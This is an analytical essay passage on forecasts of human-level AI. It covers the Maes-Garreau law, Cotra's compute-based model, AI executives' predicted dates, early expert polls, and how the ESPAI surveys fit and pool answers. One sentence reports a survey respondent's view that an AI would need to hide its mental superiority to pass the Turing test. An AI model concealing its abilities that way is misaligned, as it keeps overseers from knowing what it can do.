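A less flattering explanation for the dates is that predictors hope to live to see them. Kevin Kelly, a former editor of *Wired*, named this idea in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, published in The Technium in 2007. Under his law, most of the favorable predictions about future technology will fall just inside the predictor's lifetime. He observed that most people born around 1950 would be dead by 2040, which was also the average date he had found in predictions of the Singularity.

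The Maes-Garreau law is named partly after Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab. In a 1993 talk called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea", she compared the dates when people expected to download their minds into computers with the years when they would turn seventy. Her colleague, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, later recalled that the years matched for everyone. Maes did not write up the talk or keep the data, so the evidence is Brooks's memory of it. The law is also named after the journalist Joel Garreau, who had noticed a similar hope for other technologies.

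Kelly compared the Singularity predictions he could find with the predictors' birth dates. In half of the cases, the predicted date fell within the predictor's lifetime, assuming the predictor lived to 100. This is poor support for the law's distinctive claim, that the dates cluster near the end of the predictor's life, because many people who expect an event in the next fifty years will live to that date anyway.

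Armstrong and Sotala tested that claim on 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's lifespan. Only 12 (22%) fell within five years before or after the predictor's expected death. Sotala also did a simpler check, reported in *AI timeline predictions are we getting better* (Armstrong 2012), in which he assumed that everyone lives to 80. On that assumption, 31 predictions placed AI within the predictor's lifetime and 34 placed it later. When he kept only each person's earliest prediction, the counts were 19 and 27.

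These counts depend on the assumed lifespan. Kurzweil, born in 1948, would see his predicted 2045 Singularity if he lived to 100 but miss it by seventeen years if he died at 80. Comparing people's ages with how many years away they place AI avoids this problem. If people placed AI near the end of their lives, a thirty-year-old would put it about fifty years away and a seventy-year-old about ten, so the two numbers would have a strong negative correlation. In AI Impacts' data, the correlation was −0.017, practically zero.

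AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* suggests how Maes's observation could be right even though the law fails for human-level AI, the milestone most forecasters now discuss. Her subjects were predicting a technology that would save them from dying, and wishful thinking should be strongest there. Human-level AI by itself would not necessarily save them. The law may therefore hold for mind uploading, and perhaps for a Singularity of Kurzweil's kind. Nobody has tested this explanation with data that still exist.

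### Cotra's estimate

Armstrong complained that surprisingly few predictors split the problem into parts they could estimate separately. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, did so in her 2020 draft report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. She tried to estimate when someone could afford enough computation to train a transformative AI (TAI) model.

She began with the amount of computation needed to train transformative AI using 2020 methods. Nobody knew this amount, so she estimated it from several comparisons with biology. The lowest was the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood, about 10²⁴ operations. The highest was all the computation performed by animals' nervous systems over evolution, about 10⁴¹. She weighted each comparison, then estimated how fast better algorithms would reduce the requirement, how fast computing would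 get cheaper, and how much a developer would be willing to spend. This gave a probability for each year, with about a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median of around 2050.

Cotra's method resembles Kurzweil's in that both start from the brain and extend a trend in hardware prices. But Kurzweil compared the brain with the computing power needed to run a machine, while Cotra focused mainly on the far greater amount of computation needed to train one. She also spread her uncertainty over 17 orders of magnitude, while he used a single figure. Armstrong's objection still partly applies, because her model gives little weight to the possibility that a missing idea is needed and no amount of computation can replace it.

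In August 2022 she moved her median to about 2040 and raised her probability by 2036 to 35%, partly because she had adopted a more specific and somewhat lower bar. AI that could automate AI research would now be enough, since it would bring about the rest. She also thought it more plausible that developers could train such a system on short tasks, which takes much less computation than training on long ones. Models had also kept improving as they grew, without the major setbacks that might have counted against her approach. Some of the ten-year change came from the lower bar rather than from faster progress in AI than expected.

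Her colleague Holden Karnofsky drew on her report in August 2021 but gave a later median than either of hers. According to *Timeline of AI timelines*, he put the chance of transformative AI at about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. Within a year of the model's publication, two people at the same organization who both used it had medians ten years apart. The gap may have grown to twenty years by 2022, unless Karnofsky had also revised his estimate.

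### What company leaders predict

The heads of AI companies now name much earlier dates than Cotra did. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said AI systems would be broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. Elon Musk predicted in late 2024 that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025, and that by 2030 it would "100%" exceed all humans combined. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes both, along with Altman's remark that AGI would probably arrive before Donald Trump's presidential term ends in January 2029.

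Musk's dates also vary with the event he is forecasting. In May 2022 he expected AGI by 2029, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus challenged him to a $100,000 bet on it. Musk later forecast a machine smarter than any person by 2025, four years before his date for AGI, although most people would consider it the harder achievement.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind shortened his AGI forecast during 2026. In April he thought AGI was very likely within five years, and in June he said three to five. By October he said two to three, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). The far end of his forecast moved from spring 2031 to autumn 2029, so the months that passed do not explain the shorter forecast. However, Kanchwala warns in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that news outlets disagree about Hassabis's earlier figures, and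 some reported longer ones in February.

Hassabis defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed an "Einstein Test" for it that very few humans would pass. Researchers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915.

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with him, forecasts a less demanding milestone, "Minimal AGI", which he defines as an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive work people can typically do. Digg (2026), in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, reported in November that he put the chance of reaching it before 2028 at over 50%, with 65% as a provisional figure. His date is about a year earlier than Hassabis's, but both forecasts could be right, because a machine could match a typical person some time before it matched Einstein.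 Legg also allows for a later date, unlike Musk, who gave "100%" for 2030.

| Speaker | When | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | Late 2024 | AI more intelligent than any single human | End of 2025 |
| Musk | Late 2024 | AI more intelligent than all humans combined | 2030 |
| Amodei | January 2025 | AI better than almost all humans at almost all things | 2026 or 2027 |
| Altman | 2025 | AGI | Before January 2029 |
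| Hassabis | October 2026 | AI with all human cognitive abilities | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
| Legg | November 2026 | AI that can do what people can typically do | Over 50% before 2028 |

Some dates are not tied to a defined event. The *State of AI Report*, an annual industry review, uses the label "AGI 2027" without defining AGI, so no result could prove it right or wrong. OpenAI already applies the term to the present. It launched its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026 with the message "Welcome to the AGI era," as Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, conceded that AGI was a "gray, fuzzy thing". When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

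### Commercial interest and inside knowledge

Brockman's answer refers to an earlier agreement with Microsoft, under which the arrival of AGI had contractual consequences. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, argues that AGI has since become a marketing term, so a company has nothing to lose by announcing it. One basis for Hassabis's shorter timeline, according to 澎湃新闻, is progress at Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company he also runs. Isomorphic had raised $2.1 billion in May and had not yet tested a drug in people. His evidence partly overlaps with his financial interest, so it is hard for an outsider to discount one without discarding the other.

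People with a commercial interest in AI do not always name an early date, though. Gizmodo also cites Marc Benioff, whose company Salesforce sells AI products, as calling the excitement about AGI "hypnosis". A firm that sells software built on other companies' models gains less from the belief that those models will soon replace everything. The companies that train the largest models probably have the strongest incentive to name an early date, because they must persuade investors to fund the next model years before it earns anything.

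But the leaders of those companies also see new models months before release, and they know how much computing power they have ordered and how much AI has sped up their research. This knowledge should help most with forecasts for the next year or so. Yet AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks both Musk's end-of-2025 date and Amodei's forecast that AI would be writing 90% of code by 2025 as missed.

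A forecast of two or three years depends largely on whether current methods can supply the abilities that today's models lack. An executive who can see the next model still can't tell whether the one after it will need a new idea, so Armstrong's problem of predicting insight applies to insiders too. Leaders who share investors, staff and published research may also influence one another, so their forecasts provide less evidence than those of the same number of independent observers. Kanchwala notes that their agreement on a date doesn't prove it right, especially as their definitions differ.

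The leaders' dates deserve more credit than the older predictions in one respect. Amodei, Hassabis and Legg will probably still be in their jobs when their dates arrive, whereas a date twenty years away usually raises the suspicion that the speaker will have retired before anyone can check it. A public failure could also damage their credibility with the investors they are supposed to be courting. Both facts make it more likely that they believe what they say. That doesn't make them good forecasters, since Simon and Minsky presumably believed their predictions too.

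Cotra had no model to sell, so her forecast is a partial check on the dates company leaders give. She published her reasons so that others could dispute them. She also moved her date closer, but her 2022 median was still more than ten years later than the dates company leaders now give. She made that forecast before the models of the past four years existed, so the gap could be due to newer evidence, the effect of running a company, or both.

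## The surveys that produced the 2040 to 2050 estimate

Public predictions come only from people who chose to announce a date. Surveys avoid this problem by putting the question to people, but researchers have to decide whom to ask and can't make anyone reply. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), which the group has since extended, includes ten polls on human-level AI from before 2014. The smallest had about ten respondents and the largest had 888, though almost nothing is known about who those 888 were.

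### Seven polls with different questions

In 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence estimated when a computing system would reach "intelligence at adult human level". Donald Michie published the results the next year but said little about the method. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself. Respondents seem to have had five options: 5, 10, 20, 50 or more than 50 years. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, by Open Philanthropy's Luke Muehlhauser, gives the result as 27% for 20 years or less, 32% for 20 to 50 years and 42% for more than 50. The median answer was 50 years, or 2022.

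Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, points out that this median was further away than in almost every later survey, where it was usually 30 to 40 years ahead. Early AI researchers have a reputation for absurd optimism, but this group doesn't seem to deserve it. Some may have expected human-level AI in 35 years and chosen 50 because they had so few options. Even so, about three-fifths of the group gave dates that had passed by 2022 without human-level AI.

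The next expert survey Muehlhauser knows of came in 2005, when William Bainbridge reported the views of 26 contributors to reports on nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing and cognitive science. He asked when people would have the computing power and knowledge to build machines "functionally equivalent to the human brain". The median answer was 2085. AI Impacts' *Bainbridge Survey* notes that few of the contributors worked in AI. They therefore knew less about the subject than AI researchers but also had less reason to be hopeful about it.

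The next poll took place in 2006 at AI@50, a conference at Dartmouth College for the fiftieth anniversary of the summer project that launched AI as a field. Participants voted on when machines would first be able to simulate "learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". The organizers never published the results, but Müller and Bostrom obtained them. Of 123 voters, 23 (19%) chose a date within 50 years, 50 (41%) chose more than 50 years, and another 50 chose "never".

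AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* repeats Muehlhauser's warnings that many of the voters were probably students and that some may have thought "every aspect of human intelligence" included consciousness. Another vote on the same day supports the second warning. The organizers asked when people would understand the architecture of the brain well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought. Of 110 voters, 46% chose a date within 50 years, and only 14% said "never". Someone who expects people to learn enough to simulate human thought has little reason to say that machines will never simulate "every aspect of human intelligence", unless they think the phrase includes something harder.

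In 2007 the futurist Bruce Klein, then at the AI company Novamente and the Singularity Institute, asked online, "When will AI surpass human-level intelligence?" About half of his 888 respondents gave a date before 2050. AI Impacts' *Klein AGI Survey* describes them as "friends" of an unspecified nature. The large sample reduces random error, but it can't correct for the selection bias that is likely when an AGI enthusiast surveys friends.

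*How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) describes a more detailed poll of 21 people at AGI-09, a March 2009 conference for researchers who wanted to build AGI. All but four were active AI researchers, and six were doctoral students. They gave dates for four milestones, including the Turing test, which a machine passes by conversing well enough to be taken for a person. The median year by which they gave a 50% chance of success was 2030 for an AI that could match a third-grade pupil, 2040 for the Turing test and 2045 for Nobel-quality science.

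The participants disagreed about which milestone would come first. One expected a machine to produce Nobel-quality science before passing the Turing test, because it would have to hide its mental superiority to pass. Some asked which Turing test the researchers meant. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* reports that the researchers told them to think of an hour-long conversation, since a chatbot might pass a five-minute one by trickery. Later summaries usually report only the 2040 date for the Turing test. If they had used the date for Nobel-quality science instead, the poll's "human-level AI" date could have been five years later.

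Participants changed their dates by only a few years when they assumed an extra $100 billion a year in funding. Many of them thought progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few capable people, which in Armstrong's terms is insight rather than grind. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011), the academic version of the study, concluded only that people should take the possibility of human-level AI in the near term seriously.

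Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom polled 35 participants at a conference on machine intelligence in Oxford in January 2011, about 41% of those they asked. They introduced the three-part question that Müller and Bostrom later adapted: by what year would there be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level machine intelligence, assuming that no global catastrophe halted progress? The median answers were 2028, 2050 and 2150. In a blog post about the results, *When will we get our robot overlords?* (Anders3, 2011), Sandberg found no real differences between philosophers, AI researchers and other academics. He called the poll "a small study of a self selected group" that proved nothing in particular. Its participants also overlapped considerably with the AGI-09 audience, so the two polls are not independent.

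In 2011 and 2012 Alexander Kruel interviewed 37 people, about half of whom worked on AGI, and their median estimate was 2035. His definition was easier to meet, because the AI had to match people only at science, mathematics, engineering and programming.

| Poll | Event | People | Median year | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michie, 1972 | Intelligence at adult human level | 67 | 2022 | 50 |
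| Bainbridge, 2005 | Machines equivalent to the human brain | 26 | 2085 | 80 |
| AI@50, 2006 | Simulation of every aspect of human intelligence | 123 | After 2056 | More than 50 |
| Klein, 2007 | AI surpasses human-level intelligence | 888 | Around 2050 | About 43 |
| AGI-09, 2009 | Turing test | 21 | 2040 | 31 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011 | Human-level machine intelligence | 35 | 2050 | 39 |
| Kruel, 2011–12 | AI as good as people at science and engineering | 37 | 2035 | 23–24 |

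Since 2005, every poll with a median of about 2050 or earlier had drawn heavily on people who worked on AGI or took a special interest in it. The two polls of broader groups, Bainbridge's and AI@50, gave later dates.

The economist Robin Hanson informally asked roughly ten AI experts how far their own subfield had come toward human-level ability in the past twenty years. About half of the answers were between 5% and 10% of the way. At that pace, covering the full distance would take 200 to 400 years. Hanson's method had the advantage of asking experts about work they had seen for themselves, but it forecasts well only if the pace stays the same. Only one of the six experts who commented on the pace thought progress had sped up.

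### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

Müller and Bostrom improved on these polls by putting the same question to groups with different views of AI. Under their definition, a machine has high-level machine intelligence if it matches or beats a typical person's performance in "most human professions". The definition sets no limit on cost. They later thought they should have specified whether "most" meant most of the professions that exist or the professions in which most people work. One expert also said it was unclear what a typical human was.

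Respondents chose the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, or ticked "never". They had to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", so their dates are earlier than if they had also allowed for a major war or economic collapse.

The first group, PT-AI, came from a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI that Müller organized. Its members were mostly theorists, and many were critical of claims that AI would progress easily. The AGI group came from two conferences in Oxford in December 2012. Müller and Bostrom organized one and hosted the other. Most participants did technical work and wanted the field to return to general intelligence. EETN is the Greek association for AI, which admits only published researchers. TOP100 consisted of the hundred most-cited living AI authors according to a Microsoft search engine.

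| Group | Invited | Answered | Response rate | 10% year | 50% year | 90% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 88 | 43 | 49% | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| AGI | 111 | 72 | 65% | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| EETN | 250 | 26 | 10% | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| TOP100 | 100 | 29 | 29% | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 549 | 170 | 31% | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

AI Impacts lists the TOP100 group's median years as 2022, 2040 and 2075, but those are the medians for all four groups combined. This error makes it look as if the most-cited scientists expected HLMI ten years earlier than they did.

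Müller and Bostrom summarized the 50% year as "2040–50", which is probably the main origin of the popular range. Their range runs from the combined median to the latest group medians. It does not show how uncertain the respondents were; their 10% and 90% years were more than fifty years apart.

The combined median of 2040 depends heavily on the AGI group, the only one of the four with a median that early. Its members were 20% of the people invited but gave 42% of the answers, because they replied at a much higher rate. The AGI and PT-AI groups, both drawn from conferences that Müller and Bostrom had organized or hosted, together gave 68% of the answers, while the hundred most-cited authors gave 17%. The simple average of the four group medians is 2047, so weighting the groups equally would probably have moved the headline date to the later 2040s. The 170 answers came from fewer than 170 people,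 because anyone who belonged to two groups answered once but was counted in both.

Müller and Bostrom left "never" answers out of their averages. Only seven people (4%) said HLMI would never reach a 50% chance, so including them as very late dates would hardly change the 2040 median. But 28 people (16.5%) said the chance would never reach 90%, and including them would probably push the date for a 90% chance past 2075.

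The next question is closer to the Singularity in Good's sense. Respondents estimated the chance that, once HLMI existed, a machine would greatly surpass every human in most professions. The median estimate was 10% within two years of HLMI and 75% within thirty. The thirty-year median varied widely by group: 90% in AGI, 60% in PT-AI, 55% in EETN and 50% in TOP100.

These answers show that the groups differ more about superintelligence than their HLMI dates suggest. The AGI group gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2040 and a 90% chance of superintelligence within thirty years of HLMI, which implies at least a 45% chance of superintelligence by 2070. For TOP100, the same calculation gives at least 25% by 2080. Both figures are rough because they combine medians from separate questions. They also leave out cases where HLMI arrives late but superintelligence follows quickly.

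The groups also differed on whether HLMI would be good for humanity. On average, the AGI group gave a 24% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, three times the TOP100 figure.

### A poll that named the Singularity

Emerj, a market research company that studies AI in business, later interviewed 32 AI researchers with PhDs and asked them directly about the Singularity. *When Will We Reach the Singularity?*, Emerj's report on the interviews, defines the Singularity as a future event in which computer intelligence exceeds human intelligence, with profound consequences for society. Of the respondents, 45% expected it before 2060, 34% later, and 21% thought it was unlikely ever to happen. These percentages fit 29 answers (13, 10 and 6 people), so three of the 32 researchers may not have answered this question.

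The most common answer was 2036 to 2060, which seems to agree with the earlier polls, but the agreement depends on how the six people who thought the Singularity unlikely ever to occur are counted. The median answer falls between 2036 and 2060 if they are left out, and between 2060 and 2100 if they are counted as later than any date.

Emerj concludes that its respondents expected the Singularity sooner than Müller and Bostrom's did, partly because it misread the 2075 figure. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave a 90% chance that HLMI would arrive by 2075, but Emerj took this to mean a 90% chance that it would arrive after 2075.

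The two designs also differ too much for a close comparison. Emerj's respondents each chose a period, while Müller and Bostrom's gave years for three probabilities. Someone who chose "2036 to 2060" may think that the Singularity is more likely than not by 2060, or only that this period is more likely than any other. Emerj also used the word "Singularity", which Müller and Bostrom had avoided. The wording may explain why 21% of Emerj's respondents rejected the event, while only 4% of Müller and Bostrom's said that HLMI would never reach a 50% chance. The gap may also reflect the more extreme event Emerj asked about, or its small sample, in which a few people would change the percentages noticeably.

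### Whether only believers replied

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI since the 1960s, was a keynote speaker at Müller's 2011 conference. He refused to fill in the questionnaire, calling it biased and "a waste of time". If most people who shared his view also refused, the results would mainly reflect the dates expected by people who already believed HLMI was coming.

To check whether non-respondents expected HLMI later than respondents did, Müller and Bostrom chose 28 non-respondents at random, 11 from PT-AI and 17 from TOP100, and pressed them by personal email to answer. Three did so. The one from PT-AI gave a 50% year decades later than the group's median, though slightly earlier than its mean. The two from TOP100 gave much earlier dates than their group, with an average 50% year of 2025. Müller and Bostrom found no evidence that non-respondents expected HLMI later, but they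 warned that the sample was too small for a confident judgment.

The check is even weaker than its size suggests, because 25 of the 28 people still did not reply. Someone who shared Dreyfus's opinion of the questionnaire would be among the least likely to answer a second request. Muehlhauser (2015), in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, treats the two TOP100 replies as weak evidence against a bias.

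There is better evidence that some skeptics did reply. About 18% of respondents ticked a box saying that no method would ever contribute to HLMI. PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments* includes an anonymous respondent who had "no interest or opinion" about the questions. So the respondents were not all believers, but we can't tell from these answers whether the poll had the right proportion of skeptics. At AI@50, where people voted in the conference room instead of deciding whether to answer an email, 41% said "never". Some of the difference must come from AI@50's harder milestone, but nobody can tell how much.

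Only 29 of the 100 scientists in the TOP100 survey responded. Their median 50% year was 2050, which means that about 15 of them gave that year or an earlier one. Depending on how the other 71 would have answered, the share of all 100 giving 2050 or earlier could be anywhere from about 15% to about 86%. Neither extreme is likely, but the responses don't show where in that range the true share falls.

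Yet Muehlhauser considers TOP100 the best of these samples. In most of the others, the respondents were mainly people outside AI, enthusiasts for human-level AI, or people chosen without an objective standard. He recommended repeating the TOP100 survey every few years with up to 300 scientists and a much higher response rate. Since 2016, researchers have instead surveyed hundreds or thousands of authors at AI conferences. These samples are larger, but non-response remains a problem.

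The early polls are better evidence of what people believed than of when HLMI would arrive, and Müller and Bostrom said they aimed to "gauge the perception". Some of the most-cited AI scientists of 2013 thought HLMI was as likely as not by 2050, so the idea was not confined to futurists. Muehlhauser adds that experts could have agreed HLMI was at least a century away but did not. He still concluded that people knew "very little" about the date, and his own 70% interval in 2015 ran from 2025 to 2135.

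## How surveys of AI researchers turn many answers into one year

The best known of these newer polls is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 round produced the 2047 date for HLMI. To get it, the researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50%. Each step involves choices, some of which move the date by years.

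### Three answers from each participant

For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues tried to reach everyone who had published in the previous year at six leading AI venues, five conferences and one journal. They collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066, of which 18,459 worked. They offered each person $50 because a pilot had shown that payment substantially raised the response rate. 2,778 people, or 15%, answered at least one question. Selecting experts by publication leaves the organizers less discretion than inviting the audience of their own conference, as Müller and Bostrom had done. But it selects people for their skill at AI research, which Grace and colleagues acknowledge is different from skill at forecasting.

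To keep the survey short, the researchers gave each participant a random selection of the questions. They analyzed answers about HLMI from 1,714 people and about full automation of labor from 774. They also randomly assigned each participant to see all the timing questions in either the fixed-years or the fixed-probabilities framing.

Suppose a participant is assigned the HLMI question in the fixed-probabilities framing. She is asked to consider whether the machines would be feasible, not whether anyone would adopt them. She should ignore tasks in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". She answers that HLMI has a 10% chance of arriving within 5 years, a 50% chance within 20 and a 90% chance within 50. These were real participants' median answers to the three questions.

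Respondents randomly assigned the fixed-years framing gave the chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) within 10, 20 and 40 years. For the other milestones, they were asked about 50 years instead of 40. This difference began as a mistake in an earlier questionnaire, and the researchers kept it so that they could compare surveys.

They then cleaned the data. If someone answered "2033" when the question asked for a number of years, they changed the answer to 10. They removed answers that were incomplete, lacked a number, or gave probabilities that fell as time passed, which is impossible for a cumulative probability. In all, they discarded up to 8% of the answers about milestones. They recorded "never" as 100 million years.

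### A curve through three points

Three points don't show what the participant thinks about other years. The researchers need her whole curve to combine her answers with those of people who saw the other framing. They also need it to compare surveys, since "within 20 years" meant 2042 to someone answering in 2022 and 2043 to someone answering in 2023.

They used the gamma distribution, a family of curves with two adjustable numbers, one for the shape and one for the scale. For each participant, they chose the curve *F* that made the sum of squared errors as small as possible:

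(*p*₁ − *F*(*t*₁))² + (*p*₂ − *F*(*t*₂))² + (*p*₃ − *F*(*t*₃))²

Here *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ are her three probabilities, and *t*₁, *t*₂ and *t*₃ are the matching numbers of years. A gamma curve with a shape of 1.5 that passes through 50% at 20 years almost matches the invented participant's answers. It reaches 10% at 4.9 years and 90% at 53 years.

Other answers fit badly, because a curve with two adjustable numbers can't pass through every set of three points. The reanalysis from AI Impacts describes a participant who gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, but the curve fitted to their answers gave it 99.98%. The curve cut the chance of it taking longer than 150 years from one in ten to one in 5,000. The fitting method allows such errors because it measures them in percentage points, so the gap between 90% and 99.98% counts no more than the gap between 50% and 60%.

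More than 15% of the fits had serious problems of this kind. But when the reanalysis replaced the gamma curves with more flexible ones that passed through all three points, the pooled forecast hardly changed. Most of the original fits were acceptable, so the choice of curve matters much more for a single person's forecast than for the survey's headline date.

### Averaging the curves

The next step has a much larger effect. For each year, the researchers averaged the probabilities from all the participants' curves:

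*F*(*t*) = (*F*₁(*t*) + *F*₂(*t*) + … + *F*ₙ(*t*)) / *n*

The median year is the point at which this average reaches 50%, and it can be far from the average of the participants' own median years. Take two people, one who gives HLMI a 50% chance within 10 years and another who gives it a 50% chance within 100. Suppose both have exponential curves, the simplest kind of gamma curve. The first person's probability after *t* years is 1 − 2^(−*t*/10), and the second person's is 1 − 2^(−*t*/100). Their average is 50% when

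2^(−*t*/10) + 2^(−*t*/100) = 1

which happens at about 26 years, even though the midpoint of their two answers is 55. By then the first person's probability has risen to 84%, and the second person's is still only 16%. The pooled forecast is therefore a coin flip at a date when neither of them thinks the odds are anywhere near even.

| | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 1.5 years | 10 years | 33 years |
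| Second person | 15 years | 100 years | 332 years |
| Midpoint of their answers | 8 years | 55 years | 183 years |
| Averaged curve | 3 years | 26 years | 232 years |

The averaged curve reaches 10% early because the first person supplies nearly all of the probability in the first few years. It reaches 90% late because, once the first person is almost certain, the remaining probability comes from the second. Averaging therefore spreads the pooled forecast over many years when people disagree, even if each of them is fairly confident. In the 2023 survey, the averaged HLMI curve reaches 20% in 2031, 50% in 2047 and 80% in 2110.

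Averaging the years directly would be simpler, but a few extreme answers would outweigh all the others. Among participants who saw the fixed-probabilities framing, the median time until a 50% chance of HLMI was 20 years, and the mean was 1,310. For a 90% chance, the median was 50 years and the mean was about 457,000. About four answers of "never", each counted as 100 million years, would be enough to produce that mean.

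Another option is to take the median probability for each year. Suppose a third person, also with an exponential curve, joins the pair above and gives HLMI a 50% chance within 40 years. The median of the three curves reaches 50% at 40 years and the averaged curve at about 31, while the average of their three answers is 50 years. In the survey data, AI Impacts found that medians gave lower probabilities than averages in the early years and higher ones later, which narrowed the pooled forecast but left the date for a 50% chance of HLMI much the same. The reanalysis favors medians, but with "very low" confidence that they are an improvement.

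Some forecasters recommend a third method, the geometric mean of odds, which gives more weight to extreme opinions. If one person puts the chance of an event at 10% and another at 1%, their ordinary average is 5.5% and the geometric mean gives 3.2%. If the second person lowers her figure tenfold, to 0.1%, the average falls only to about 5%, while the geometric mean falls to 1.0%. But one person who is completely certain can determine the whole group's result. Many ESPAI participants gave probabilities of exactly 0% or 100%, so using the method on these data requires first deciding how much of that certainty to believe.

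### The HLMI dates since 2016

| Survey | Participants | 50% chance of HLMI | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |

AI Impacts first published the 2022 result as 2059. According to Grace and colleagues, small changes to the code and data cleaning later moved it to 2060. Between the last two surveys in the table, the year for a 10% chance moved from 2029 to 2027, a smaller change than in the median.

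The date barely changed in the six years after 2016, then moved 13 years earlier in the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. ChatGPT came out during those months, but the researchers also invited a wider group, writing to a random half of the people who had published at two conferences in 2022 and adding four more venues in 2023. The new invitees don't seem to explain the change, because participants who had published at the original two conferences made up 58% of the 2023 sample and held very similar opinions to the rest. Changes to the questionnaire don't seem to explain it either, since AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes almost all of its questions as identical to those in the earlier rounds. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because Grace and colleagues tested the difference among people who saw the fixed-probabilities framing and obtained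 a *p*-value of .0001.

It is less clear what the participants had learned. For 32 narrower tasks that appeared in both surveys, such as folding laundry or winning a mathematics competition, the expected dates moved only one year earlier on average. If participants had only concluded that AI was progressing faster, the dates for these nearer milestones would probably have moved more. Participants may instead have changed their minds about how much work would remain after those tasks.

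AI Impacts ran the next survey in December 2024 and posted the paper, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*, in September 2026. The title suggests that expected dates had become earlier again, but at least one had become later. In 2023 the pooled forecast gave AI a 50% chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, by about 2050. In the 2024 survey, that date was about 2054, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd also reports that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics by October 2026. The researchers had answered the survey almost two years before the paper appeared, when they had not seen any of the models of 2025 and 2026.

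The researchers also asked participants what would follow HLMI. They described an argument much like Good's, in which AI does nearly all research and technological progress becomes more than ten times faster within five years. In both 2022 and 2023, the median participant gave the argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. The researchers also asked how soon after HLMI machines would be vastly better than people at every profession. The median answers were a 10% chance within two years and a 60% chance within thirty, compared with 10% and 75% in Müller and Bostrom's poll. A typical participant therefore thinks an intelligence explosion soon after HLMI is possible but doesn't expect one, and would not accept 2047 as its date.

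### Why the two framings give different dates

Researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years under the fixed-probabilities framing and within 34 years under the fixed-years framing, although the two questions are logically equivalent. This 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year change between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

The invented participant's curve comes from the median fixed-probabilities answers, and it can be compared with the answers of people who saw the other framing.

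| Time after the survey | Her curve | Median fixed-years answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 24% | 10% |
| 20 years | 50% | 30% |
| 40 years | 81% | 50% |

The gap therefore appears in the raw answers, before any averaging of curves. The mean answers in the fixed-years group were 35% for 20 years and 55% for 40 years. A straight line between those two points crosses 50% at about 35 years, almost the same as the published figure of 34.

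Random assignment means that the two groups should have held similar views before they saw the question, so the wording must have caused most of the difference, though it is less clear how. People may have no settled forecast and take cues from the numbers in the question. Someone asked about 40 years may start to think of 40 years as a reasonable time for the event to take. The fixed-probabilities framing may also push skeptics toward earlier dates, because it asks for a year by which HLMI is 90% likely. Skeptics can answer "never", but the obvious way to complete the form is to enter a number. In the fixed-years group, at least 15% of people gave HLMI no more than a 10% chance within 40 years, while about 85% of the other group gave it a 90% chance within a century.

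The same pattern appeared in 2016 and 2022, and it affects the other milestones too. The median person in the fixed-years group gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do a retail salesperson's job by 2043. In the fixed-probabilities group, only about 15% of people chose 2043 or later.

Small changes to a question can matter even more outside this survey. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates estimated the risk that AI poses to humanity's existence. Their estimates were nearly a million times lower when the question came with examples of other unlikely events. Grace and colleagues treat such effects as evidence that even pooled answers to a well-written question may predict the future poorly.

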